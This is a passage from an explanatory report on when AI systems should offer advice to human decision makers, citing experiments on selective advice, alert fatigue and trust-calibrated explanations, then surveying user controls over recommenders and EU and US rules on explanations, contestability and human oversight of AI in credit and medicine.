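The net value is −0.0005, so the advice does slightly more harm than good before we count any interruption. The AI is right about 90% of the time here, but when it disagrees with this user, it is wrong 70% of the time. The loss is this small only because she rejects most of the wrong advice.

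Interruptions further raise the threshold for giving advice. If a mistake costs $1,000 and reading a recommendation takes $10 worth of the user's time, the recommendation must increase the chance of a correct decision by at least one percentage point. With these figures, the system should advise only users who are wrong more than about 7% of the time.

A user who is very accurate on average may still need help with some kinds of cases. Suppose a loan officer who is right 95% of the time judges 1,000 applications. She is wrong on 32% of the 100 applications from self-employed people, but on only 2% of the other 900. If the AI's accuracy and her use of it stay as above, advice on the 100 self-employed applications adds about 16 correct decisions, and advice on the other 900 removes about 16. Advising on every application therefore gives no overall improvement, but advising only on the self-employed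 ones cuts her errors by almost a third.

### Learning when to advise

To apply the rule, a system needs to estimate both its own chance of being right, for which it can use its confidence figure, and the user's. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, trained a program to predict when advice was likely to help people estimate the risk that a defendant released before trial would break the terms of release. The program used the defendant's details, the person's estimate and an algorithm's estimate to predict when the algorithm's would be more accurate. The training data were 6,250 estimates by 250 people, for defendants whose later behaviour was known.

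They then tested this learned rule on 1,096 online participants, each of whom judged 50 defendants. Except in the group without advice, participants made their own estimate first and could revise it if the algorithm's estimate appeared. The table gives participants' Brier scores, where lower is better, and the two kinds of error when an estimate above 30% counts as high risk.

| When the algorithm's estimate appeared | Brier score | Compliant defendants rated high risk | Violators rated low risk |
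|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.281 | 52.6% | 36.3% |
| On randomly chosen cases | 0.245 | 39.4% | 43.6% |
| Always | 0.230 | 38.0% | 41.8% |
| When the learned rule predicted it would help | 0.219 | 22.9% | 51.4% |
| Only when it really was more accurate | 0.175 | 19.6% | 37.5% |

The learned rule showed advice in 37% of cases and gave better results than showing it every time. People with selective advice still did slightly worse by this measure than the algorithm alone, which scored about 0.20. The last row is an upper limit because it requires knowing in advance which estimate is more accurate, and that isn't possible in practice.

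Selective advice also changed which mistakes people made. About a third of the defendants broke the terms of their release. Based on the figures, for every 1,000 defendants, people given selective advice would rate about 100 fewer compliant defendants high risk than people given constant advice. They would also rate about 30 more violators low risk. Constant advice would be better for a court that considers the second error more than about three times as bad as the first. The learned rule was optimized only for accuracy, and a rule for real use would also have to account for how bad each error is.

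People who saw the algorithm's advice less often also kept more of their own judgement. Those without advice estimated zero risk in 10.5% of cases, and these estimates were more accurate than their others. The algorithm never estimated zero, and people who always saw its advice almost stopped giving that estimate. When the learned rule decided when to show advice, people still estimated zero in 11% of cases.

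### Fitting the advice to the person

Noti and Chen used one rule for everyone, but two officers may struggle with different files. In *Who Should I Trust*, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) estimated each person's chance of being right on each case. Participants predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. After a participant judged 20 cases, a program inferred rules that matched her choices, and she could correct them. For each new case, the program applied her rules to similar past cases and calculated how often they gave the right answer.

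The AI was right 70% of the time. Participants who always saw its recommendation and confidence were right 72.0% of the time, the same as participants without AI. In a second group, the system hid the recommendation and showed only an explanation whenever the participant was more likely to be right than the AI. This group was right 75.4% of the time, but the difference could be due to chance. In a third group, the system asked for the participant's own answer first in those cases, then showed the recommendation. This group was right 76.7% of the time, a statistically significant improvement over the group that always saw the recommendation and confidence.

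Hiding the recommendation clearly reduced agreement with wrong advice. But when the AI was right on a case where the participant seemed stronger, people who couldn't see its advice did worse than people who saw it late. Delaying the recommendation kept most of the protection against wrong advice and still let people benefit from correct advice, but it added a step for the user.

People also differ in how readily they accept advice. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, include this in a rule for experts who decide first. Suppose the officer has entered "approve" and the AI would recommend refusal. If q is the chance that the AI is right, k the chance that she accepts its advice, and c the cost of resolving the disagreement as a fraction of the cost of a mistake, their rule comes to this for a choice between two options:

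k × (2q − 1) > c

With q = 0.7 and c = 0.1, the system should advise an officer who accepts half of such recommendations, because 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which is above c. It should not advise a stubborn officer who accepts a fifth, because 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, which is below c. This reasoning is sound for a single case, but it gives an overconfident officer the least advice, even if she needs it most. A bank might prefer to tolerate a few rejected warnings while it tries to change her habits. The rule also uses one acceptance rate for right and wrong advice, so it doesn't account for an officer's ability to tell them apart.

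Researchers tested personalised AI advisers, which choose when to offer advice, on simulated experts who diagnosed heart disease, judged loans and predicted which employees would leave. In one setting, the simulated doctors were right 83% of the time and a conventional AI 78%. Constant advice from that AI made the doctors' decisions worse, even when disagreements carried no penalty. In every setting, personalised advisers built from the same kind of model either improved decisions or did no harm. However, the simulated experts accepted advice according to patterns from earlier research, and real doctors may change their behaviour once they notice that the system advises them selectively.

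### Alert fatigue and the value of rarity

In the experiment on defendants, people who saw the algorithm's estimate every time adopted it exactly in 30.5% of the cases where it differed from their own. People who saw it only on randomly chosen cases did so in 68.3%. The random advice was no better than the constant advice, so its quality can't explain the gap. Within the random group, people who happened to get less advice also followed it more. Noti and Chen call this the scarcity effect.

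People benefit from following rare advice more closely only if the advice is good. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), participants solved puzzles in which they applied sets of rules to choose medicines for imaginary aliens. Those who saw recommendations with only some of the puzzles were more likely to follow a wrong one than those who saw recommendations with every puzzle. The effect disappeared under time pressure, which had already increased overreliance. In the value-of-advice calculation, less frequent advice therefore raises both the 70% and the 30%, so a system that rarely gives advice needs to be especially accurate when it does.

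When advice is constant, users may start to ignore it, a problem hospitals know as alert fatigue. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites two field studies. Lebovitz and colleagues found that radiologists in two of three departments stopped using an AI's findings in their final judgements because reconciling them with their own took too much work. Ancker and colleagues found that large numbers of alerts from a clinical system substantially reduced the share that clinicians accepted.

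A designer who assesses alerts one at a time will miss this kind of harm, because an alert that takes no time to dismiss can still make the user more likely to dismiss the next one. In the earlier example of the officer with 100 hard files, if needless recommendations on the other 900 lowered the share of right advice she followed from 70% to 50%, she would correct about five fewer mistakes on the hard files.

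### An experiment with missing advice

Wolczynski and colleagues tested whether withholding some advice keeps people receptive to the rest. In their experiment, 455 people made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. Each decision had two good options and two or three poor ones. Participants chose first, then read the AI's message and could change their answer.

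One group got advice on all eight decisions. The other got advice on six, and on two randomly chosen decisions in the middle they saw only "No advice available." The researchers had told this group that the AI would advise when its input was likely to help. Both groups got the same kind of advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option.

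| Participants | Advice on all eight | Advice on six of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Rated themselves highest in financial skill (top 30%) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Leaving out some of the advice made people who saw themselves as experts more willing to accept the advice they did get. It tended to make the others less willing, though that drop could be due to chance. The difference between the two groups' responses was statistically significant. There was no such difference between people with more and less actual skill, as measured by their first answers.

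Among the experts, the difference came mostly from a decline under constant advice. On decisions they had first got wrong, those with constant advice accepted the AI's correction 57% of the time early on and 41% later. Among those who had a break in the advice, acceptance rose from 61% to 67%. The paper attributes this increase to the lower mental effort they reported, but estimates that reduced effort accounts for only about 2 points of it, which leaves most of the effect unexplained.

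The control group's experience may be part of the explanation. At the two points where the other group got no advice, these participants got a recommendation to switch to the other good option, even if they had already chosen a good one. Such needless suggestions may be more irritating than ordinary advice. The researchers found no sign that experts who faced more disagreement accepted less advice later, but the study still compared silence with some fairly useless advice.

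The AI's advice was always right, so accepting more of it could do no harm, and the experiment can't show that abstention reduces overreliance. If the AI made mistakes, the same change in attitude might lead experts to accept more of its wrong advice. A real system would withhold its weakest advice, which could offset this effect, but in this experiment advice was withheld at random.

### Explanations when trust is low

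A system can also show every recommendation but vary what comes with it. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, asked people to rate their trust in an AI from 0 to 10 after each of 30 problems. Some participants answered school science questions, and others were doctors making diagnoses. On each problem, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, answered again and then learned the right answer.

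Trust at the start of a problem predicted how people would handle the AI's answer. When doctors disagreed with a correct AI diagnosis, they rejected it 68% of the time if their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% otherwise. The researchers therefore added an explanation supporting the AI's answer when trust was 4 or lower, and reasons it might be wrong when trust was 9 or 10.

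In a test with a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and 30 people per group, this reduced mistakes at both low and high trust. Where people and the model disagreed, people with low trust rejected 44% of its right answers instead of 65%, and people with high trust accepted 42% of its wrong answers instead of 56%. In related experiments with a simulated AI, showing explanations on every problem worked less well than showing them only at low trust, and sometimes did harm. Making people wait 10 seconds before a final decision reduced overreliance at high trust. A false message that the AI was "thinking" didn't help people with low trust.

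These results probably overstate how well the method works. The groups were small, and the main comparisons cover only moments of very low or high trust. The improvements were smaller across all disagreements. Because an explanation can change a user's later trust, the moments compared may also come from different sorts of people in each group. The method also needs to know how much the user trusts the AI. The researchers tried to infer this from the AI's recent record and the user's results, but no approach they tried reliably detected low or high trust. A bank would therefore have to keep asking its loan officers how much they trust the AI, and few would want to answer after every loan.

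### Help that arrives unasked

A programming assistant has to decide many times an hour whether to show a suggestion. Suppose a suggestion takes 5 seconds to read and saves a minute when it is useful. If the programmer can spot a bad suggestion in those 5 seconds, it is worth showing when the chance that it is useful is above one in twelve. The threshold is much higher if she misses a subtle error and has to trace it an hour later. The assistant can learn from which suggestions she accepts, but acceptance is a poor measure of correctness because people also accept code that turns out to be wrong.

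*How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) cites a user study by Chen and colleagues in which an assistant used the programmer's code and chat history to offer help unprompted. The assistant improved programmers' productivity and experience. The paper also cites an experiment by Kuang and colleagues on people looking for faults in software designs. The timing of the AI's suggestions did not affect the quality of their analysis, but they preferred suggestions that came just after a possible fault.

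Their own experiment compared help on request with help after a pause. Sixty-six people solved sliding-car puzzles in which each second cost 1 cent and each move by the AI cost 5 cents. With a button, they asked for help when they wanted it. With a timer, they chose in advance how long they could be idle before the AI made some moves for them. Performance was about the same, but people who used the timer had a higher opinion of the AI. The AI's moves were always the best available, and the users had set the timer themselves, so people might like a system less if it chose its own moments and sometimes made bad moves.

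### Directing a radiologist's attention

In breast screening, an AI can help by deciding how many radiologists read each scan. Two radiologists normally read every scan in Sweden's programme. A randomised trial there of about 106,000 women compared this with having an AI score each scan for risk first. Most scans then went to one radiologist, those with the highest scores went to two, and the AI marked suspicious areas for them.

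Gommers and colleagues published the results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and produced no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common, a difference that could be due to chance. In the interim results, the radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with AI.

This is stronger evidence than any of the laboratory experiments, because radiologists used the system on real patients over a long period. But the trial compared two complete arrangements and did not isolate the effect of explanations, so we can't tell whether the marks on the scans helped radiologists judge them or whether most of the gain came from the risk scores. The trial does show that an AI can reduce people's work and improve the result, as long as it concentrates their effort on the cases that need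 it.

### What silence tells the user

A missing recommendation is also information, but its meaning depends on the system's rule for when to advise. Under different rules, the loan officer could draw opposite conclusions from a missing recommendation.

| Why the system shows nothing | What the officer can infer | What the screen could say |
|---|---|---|
| The AI agrees with her | Her decision has some support, unless both made the same mistake | "The model reached the same decision." |
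| The AI's confidence is low | The case may be hard and deserves more care | "No recommendation: few past borrowers resemble this one." |
| She is usually right on such files | Her record is good, but she learns nothing new about this applicant | "No recommendation: you are usually more accurate than the model on these files." |
| She seems busy | Nothing about the case | "A recommendation is ready when you want it." |

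If a user mistakes silence caused by low confidence for agreement, they will relax on the files that need checking. Even with a good rule for withholding advice, silence doesn't guarantee that the user needs no advice. Noti and Chen report how often their learned rule advised and how often that choice was right. These figures imply that the algorithm's estimate would have been better than the person's in about a fifth of the cases where the rule withheld it.

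Wolczynski and colleagues argue that a system should explain its policy on when to advise, because users may otherwise think it is faulty or incompetent when it gives no advice. This is plausible, but they tested only one explanation and had no comparison group in which the system withheld advice without explaining why. They gave a general explanation once, at the start, and it didn't prevent the apparent drop in acceptance among less confident users. Those users may need to know why advice is missing in a particular case and what to do next, such as asking a colleague.

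The reason a system gives for withholding advice can influence the officer as much as a recommendation. Telling her that the model reached the same decision will reassure her whether or not the decision is right, and praising her record may make her careless. Low model confidence is the safest reason to show because it gives her grounds to look harder. The reason should appear unobtrusively beside the file, because a pop-up announcing that there is no advice would cause the interruption that withholding advice was meant to avoid.

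The bank also needs a way to find out when the system should have shown advice but didn't. If the system never shows advice on a certain kind of file, the bank can't learn whether officers would have used it well. The bank could show the recommendation on a small random share of the files where the rule would normally hide it, and compare officers' decisions on them with those on similar files without advice. The comparison would also show when a new model or an officer's growing skill had made the rule out of date.

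## Settings and legal rights that give users control

A program that chooses when to give advice will sometimes be wrong about what a user wants, and the user may notice long before the mistake is evident in the data. For example, someone who watched one video about knee surgery may not want to see more. Products offer settings that let users correct such mistakes. The table gives examples from the companies' own help pages and announcements, and the last column lists what each setting leaves unchanged.

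| Control | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Turn recommendations off | Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, can hide GitHub Copilot's suggestions in all files or for one programming language | The chat assistant still answers questions |
| Pause them | Instagram can hide suggested posts for 30 days | The posts come back unless the user pauses them again |
| Set their frequency | TikTok has sliders for how often topics such as sport or travel appear | The lowest setting doesn't remove a topic completely |
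| Ask for a reason | Facebook's "Why am I seeing this post?" lists factors behind a post's position | The order of the feed |
| Correct the data | YouTube users can delete a video from their watch history | Other signals, such as likes and subscriptions |
| Choose an unpersonalised version | Gmail can suggest phrases without adapting them to the user's own writing style | Gmail still suggests phrases |

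Users can choose some of these settings once, but must choose others repeatedly. In 2025, Google's help pages said that people could not turn off AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results. They could select a "Web" filter that showed only links, but only after searching. Other settings make users choose between personalised recommendations and hardly any. Since 2023, YouTube has shown an almost empty home page to people who turn off their watch history and have little earlier history.

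### Whether the buttons work

For Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?*, Ricks and McCrosky (2022) tested YouTube's controls with 22,722 volunteers, who installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting videos. The button sent YouTube one of four kinds of negative feedback, or nothing for a control group. Ricks and McCrosky then counted later recommendations that resembled the rejected videos. Compared with the control group's button, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of these recommendations, deleting the video from the watch history prevented 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%.

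Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) got a much better result for "Not interested" in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*. Their automated accounts watched many videos on one topic and then tried to remove that topic from their recommendations. The button removed an average of 88% of the topic's videos from the home page but had little effect on the recommendations beside a video. The accounts used the button persistently against a single topic, which probably explains much of the better result. Ordinary users may press it once, see another similar video and give up.

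Many users never get that far. In a survey of 300 American adults by Liu, Wu and Resnick, 44% didn't know that "Not interested" existed. Of those who did, about 83% had used it to remove unwanted recommendations. Multiplying the shares gives a rough estimate of what the button does for users as a whole:

0.56 × 0.83 × 0.88 = 0.41

Using Mozilla's 11% instead of 88% gives 0.05. The button therefore removes between 5% and 40% of the recommendations that people would like to avoid, assuming everyone has equally many of them. A designer could increase this share by making the button easier to find or by making the system respond to it more strongly.

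A control can also change what people see in ways they didn't want. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a feed with the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more from untrustworthy sources, though on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. The researchers found no significant effect on political polarisation over three months. They assigned the feed at random, so people who choose it themselves may respond differently.

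### Feeling in control

People find it hard to judge whether a setting has worked, because they can't see the feed they would have had without it. In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Vaccaro, Huang and colleagues gave people feeds with settings that either worked or acted at random. People were more satisfied with their feeds when they had settings, whether or not the settings worked. When a feed didn't match their choices, they often blamed themselves.

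A little control can also make people more willing to use an AI's advice. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked people to forecast students' test scores and let them choose whether to use an imperfect model. More people chose the model if they could adjust its forecasts, and the size of the adjustment allowed made little difference. This is an easy way to reduce underreliance on a good model, but it would also encourage people to use a bad model's advice when they should ignore it.

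To find out whether users have actual control, a company should therefore count what its system shows them rather than rely on satisfaction scores. It can compare the results for the real button with those for a dummy button that does nothing, as Mozilla did.

### European rules for feeds

The EU's Digital Services Act makes some of these settings a legal requirement. Under Article 27, an online platform must explain in plain language in its terms and conditions the main criteria its recommender uses and why some count more than others. If it offers several versions of the recommender, users must be able to switch between them at any time, from the part of the interface where the recommendations appear. Small companies are exempt.

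Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to offer, for each recommender, at least one option that doesn't use profiling, which means automated analysis of personal data to assess or predict things such as someone's interests. It applies to services that the European Commission has designated as very large, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. TikTok's option without profiling shows European users videos that are popular in their area and around the world.

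The Act doesn't require the unprofiled option to be the default, so the option's effect depends on whether people find it and whether it stays selected. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram returned to the profiled feed when users left the section or reopened the app. In October 2025, a court of first instance in Amsterdam ordered Meta to make the choice easier to reach and to keep it in place.

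### What a refused borrower can demand

None of this helps someone whom a bank has refused. Suppose a woman in Vienna applies for a consumer loan of €8,000, and the bank refuses her in December 2026 after the loan officer agrees with an AI's recommendation to do so. She has rights under several laws.

| Law | What she can ask for | From whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Articles 15 and 16 | Her data, corrections to it and, if the decision was automated, an account of how it was used | The bank, or a credit agency that scored her | Now, with a reply normally due within a month |
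| GDPR, Article 22 | A human review, and a chance to give her view and contest the result | Whoever made the automated decision | Now, if the decision was solely automated |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A clear explanation of the credit assessment, human intervention, a chance to give her view, and a review | The bank | From 20 November 2026, if automated processing was involved |
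| AI Act, Article 86 | The AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | The bank, as the system's user | Unclear before 2 December 2027 |

Her bank may answer that Article 22 doesn't apply because an officer made the decision. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) calls it debatable whether Article 22 covers decisions that are largely but not solely automated. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that an agency's score can itself be the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. An applicant's claim under Article 22 is therefore stronger the more closely officers follow an outside score. A bank's records of how often its officers overrule the score could become evidence of how closely they follow it.

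The Consumer Credit Directive avoids most of this argument because automated processing need only be "involved" in the assessment, as Górski (2026) points out in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*. The directive had applied for barely two weeks by early December, according to the dates in SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), so courts have had no time to interpret it. Each member state also has to write it into its own law.

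The AI Act adds less than its wording suggests, because its right to explanation applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide one (European Commission, *Article 86*). Górski concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive therefore governs credit scoring. Article 86 could still matter for decisions that no such law covers, like a rejected job application.

The date when Article 86 starts to apply is also uncertain. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules on credit scoring, recruitment and other high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It didn't postpone the part of the Act that contains Article 86. But the right applies only if a system is high-risk, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk were postponed, so a lawyer could argue either way about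 whether the right covers a refusal in 2026.

### A €10 contract and a wrong explanation

The leading case on what an explanation must contain began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a contract worth €10 a month. The operator refused because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had assessed her credit standing automatically and found it insufficient. When she asked how the agency had reached this result, it said it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting" and claimed that saying more would reveal a trade secret.

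The explanation appears to have been wrong as well as short. According to the Court of Justice (CJEU), the information CK received, including her score, showed very good credit standing, although the actual profiling had found her unable to afford €10 a month. An expert appointed by the Viennese court said CK needed her data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. To let her check these, the expert also wanted her to have a list of scores calculated with the same rule over the six months before and after hers. This list would test the explanation's faithfulness, meaning whether the stated method produces the stated results.

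The Court ruled in February 2025, in case C-203/22, that the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how (CJEU press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because few people could understand it. The Court suggested telling her how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

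The word "actually" matters for banks that use language models to write refusal letters. If a different program produced the score, the bank would have to derive the explanation from that program and test whether it accurately reflects how the program reached the score.

### Using an explanation to contest a decision

A loan applicant who believes a refusal was right needs to know what to change, such as which debt to pay off, while one who believes it was wrong needs evidence against it. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) call these aims recourse and contestability, and argue that standard explanations are poorly suited to contestability.

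An explanation that conflicts with common sense can reveal an error somewhere among similar cases, but it is weak grounds for overturning the decision it explains. For example, an explanation might show that asking for a larger loan would have raised an applicant's score, even though larger loans are harder to repay. The model may be wrong in how it treats people who ask for more, yet still score this applicant correctly. Freiesleben and colleagues prove a version of this for several common methods.

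Freiesleben and colleagues identify stronger evidence, starting with wrong data. For example, the applicant from the earlier counterfactual, with her figures now in euros, would get the loan if her debt payments were €700 a month instead of €900. She finds that €200 of the €900 is for a car loan she finished repaying in the spring. She knew which figure to check from the counterfactual, and she can prove with a bank statement that it is wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues would also let her run the model on a limited number of alternative figures to see whether a correction would reverse the decision before she argued for it.

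Disagreement between equally good models is another ground. A bank could train 20 models on the same data that perform equally well, yet 12 would refuse a particular applicant and 8 would approve her. Either 8 or 12 of the models are wrong about her, depending on whether her figures justify refusal or approval. If the bank picked one of the models at random, there would therefore be at least a 40% chance that its decision was not the one her figures justify. This counts only errors in assessing her figures, and even a perfect assessment could lead the bank to refuse someone who would have repaid.

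New evidence can overturn a decision even if the model and the data are sound. For example, a loan applicant may be about to start a better-paid job, which isn't among the model's inputs. She would have to persuade someone at the bank that the job changes her chance of repaying, because the model can't calculate its effect.

Freiesleben and colleagues say the GDPR arguably already entitles people to all this evidence, through their rights to see their data, give their view and receive an explanation. No ruling described here goes that far, and the requirement to report disagreement between models seems the hardest to find in the law. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that banks would face extra costs and might expose proprietary information, but respond that a lender that can't give people a real chance to challenge a decision should perhaps not automate it.

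Górski makes a similar complaint from a legal perspective, arguing that technical explanations can become a "regulatory fiction", in which a company complies formally but tells the customer nothing useful. He notes that courts in Amsterdam and Austria accepted a model's general weights as sufficient, though both rulings came before the Court of Justice's judgment. In his view, a bank should justify a refusal as a judge justifies a verdict, with the facts, the relevant rules and an argument that connects them.

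This would give the applicant something to argue with, but the justification might not be faithful to what moved the score. If her postcode lowered it, a well-argued letter about her debts would hide the problem she most needs to know about. She needs both the justification and a faithful account of what moved the score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), citing Edwards and Veale, describes the opposite risk, that an accurate attribution isn't meaningful if she can't use it to contest or correct anything.

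### Whether contests make decisions better

In the experiments, explanations barely improved decisions on average, so a sceptic can object that a legal right to them imposes a burden for little gain. This objection holds for accuracy. Suppose a bank refuses loans to 1,000 people, of whom 150 would have repaid, and a tenth of each group contests the refusal. The reviewer hears from 15 people who should have got the loan and 85 who shouldn't, so even a perfect reviewer could correct only 15 of the 1,000 decisions.

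A more realistic reviewer might reverse 60% of the wrong refusals and 10% of the right ones. She would correct 9 decisions and turn 8.5 correct ones into mistakes, so accuracy would hardly change. If a bad loan costs the bank $2,000 and a wrongful refusal $500, as before, the bank would gain $4,500 and lose $17,000. Challenges improve decisions only if the reviewer can tell good ones from bad ones, which is easier when an applicant submits a bank statement than when they complain that the model seems unfair. Challenges also don't correct wrong approvals, because applicants don't contest loans they wanted.

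But the average is a poor test of a right that belongs to individuals. CK was refused a phone contract because of an assessment that contradicted what the agency had told her about it. She had a reasonable claim to know why, even if the agency's scores were accurate for most people. When an applicant contests a refusal and the bank reverses it and makes the loan, the bank also learns whether the applicant repays, which its records would not show if the refusal had stood.

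### What the loan officer will get

Under Article 13 of the AI Act, the company that provides a high-risk system must also supply instructions that let the bank, which the Act calls the deployer, interpret the system's output. The instructions must include the system's accuracy and known risks. Article 14 requires the system's design to let a human overseer understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under Article 26, the bank must assign this oversight to people with the right training and authority, and tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system.

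All three articles were due to apply in August 2026 and will now apply to credit scoring from December 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready. A system already in use by then comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank could therefore keep an old model outside these rules by leaving it unchanged, though the model would become less accurate as the economy changed.

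Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that a loan officer be able to overrule the AI, but this is a weak guarantee if she has forty files to finish before evening. The Act doesn't set a minimum number of errors she should catch. A bank that wants oversight to work would have to measure for itself how often she catches and corrects the AI's errors.

### What an American doctor can review

In the United States, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates decision support software depends partly on whether a clinician can check the AI's reasons. A 2016 law excludes some decision support from the definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. The FDA issued this guidance on 6 January and replaced it with a new version on 29 January, according to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

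In the United States, software that recommends amoxicillin to a doctor treating pneumonia must meet four criteria to avoid regulation as a device. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information such as the patient's record, and it must support a health professional's decision. It must also let the doctor independently review the basis of the recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026). A program that analyses X-rays fails the first criterion and is a device however well it explains its recommendations.

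According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that, for the review criterion, the software or its labelling identify the intended use, the intended patients, the required inputs and, in plain language, how the algorithm was developed and tested. A doctor could then see that the program takes allergies from one field of the record, find that field empty and remember that the patient reacted badly to penicillin. To catch this error, she needs to see the inputs and the medical grounds for the advice and have time to compare them with what she knows, but she doesn't need a faithful account of the model's calculations.

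The 2026 guidance relaxed the requirement that software offer a list of options. The FDA now won't enforce device rules against a program that gives a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. Physicians in the sepsis experiment did best with a single recommendation, which weakly supports the change.

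The FDA remains strict about urgent decisions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency now treats time pressure as a reason to doubt that a clinician can review the basis of a recommendation. The FDA still hasn't defined which decisions are time-critical. The National Law Review adds that the agency will also consider how automated the software is. The concern about time pressure is reasonable, since clinicians in the trauma experiment often moved on before the recommendation appeared.

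Unlike the applicant in Vienna, the doctor has no personal right to an explanation under this law. She can ask her hospital or the vendor for the basis of a recommendation, ideally before the hospital buys the software. A vendor that wants to avoid device regulation has a strong reason to provide it. If the vendor can't, it may still sell the program, but as a device under FDA rules. The exclusion doesn't cover tools for patients. When someone asks a chatbot about a rash, no doctor is there to review the basis for its answer, and the FDA's existing policies still apply if the software counts as a device.

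From 2 August 2028, the AI Act's rules on instructions and human oversight will cover a doctor in Vienna who uses AI in a high-risk medical device. The Commission may still limit those rules where medical device law already gives equal protection.
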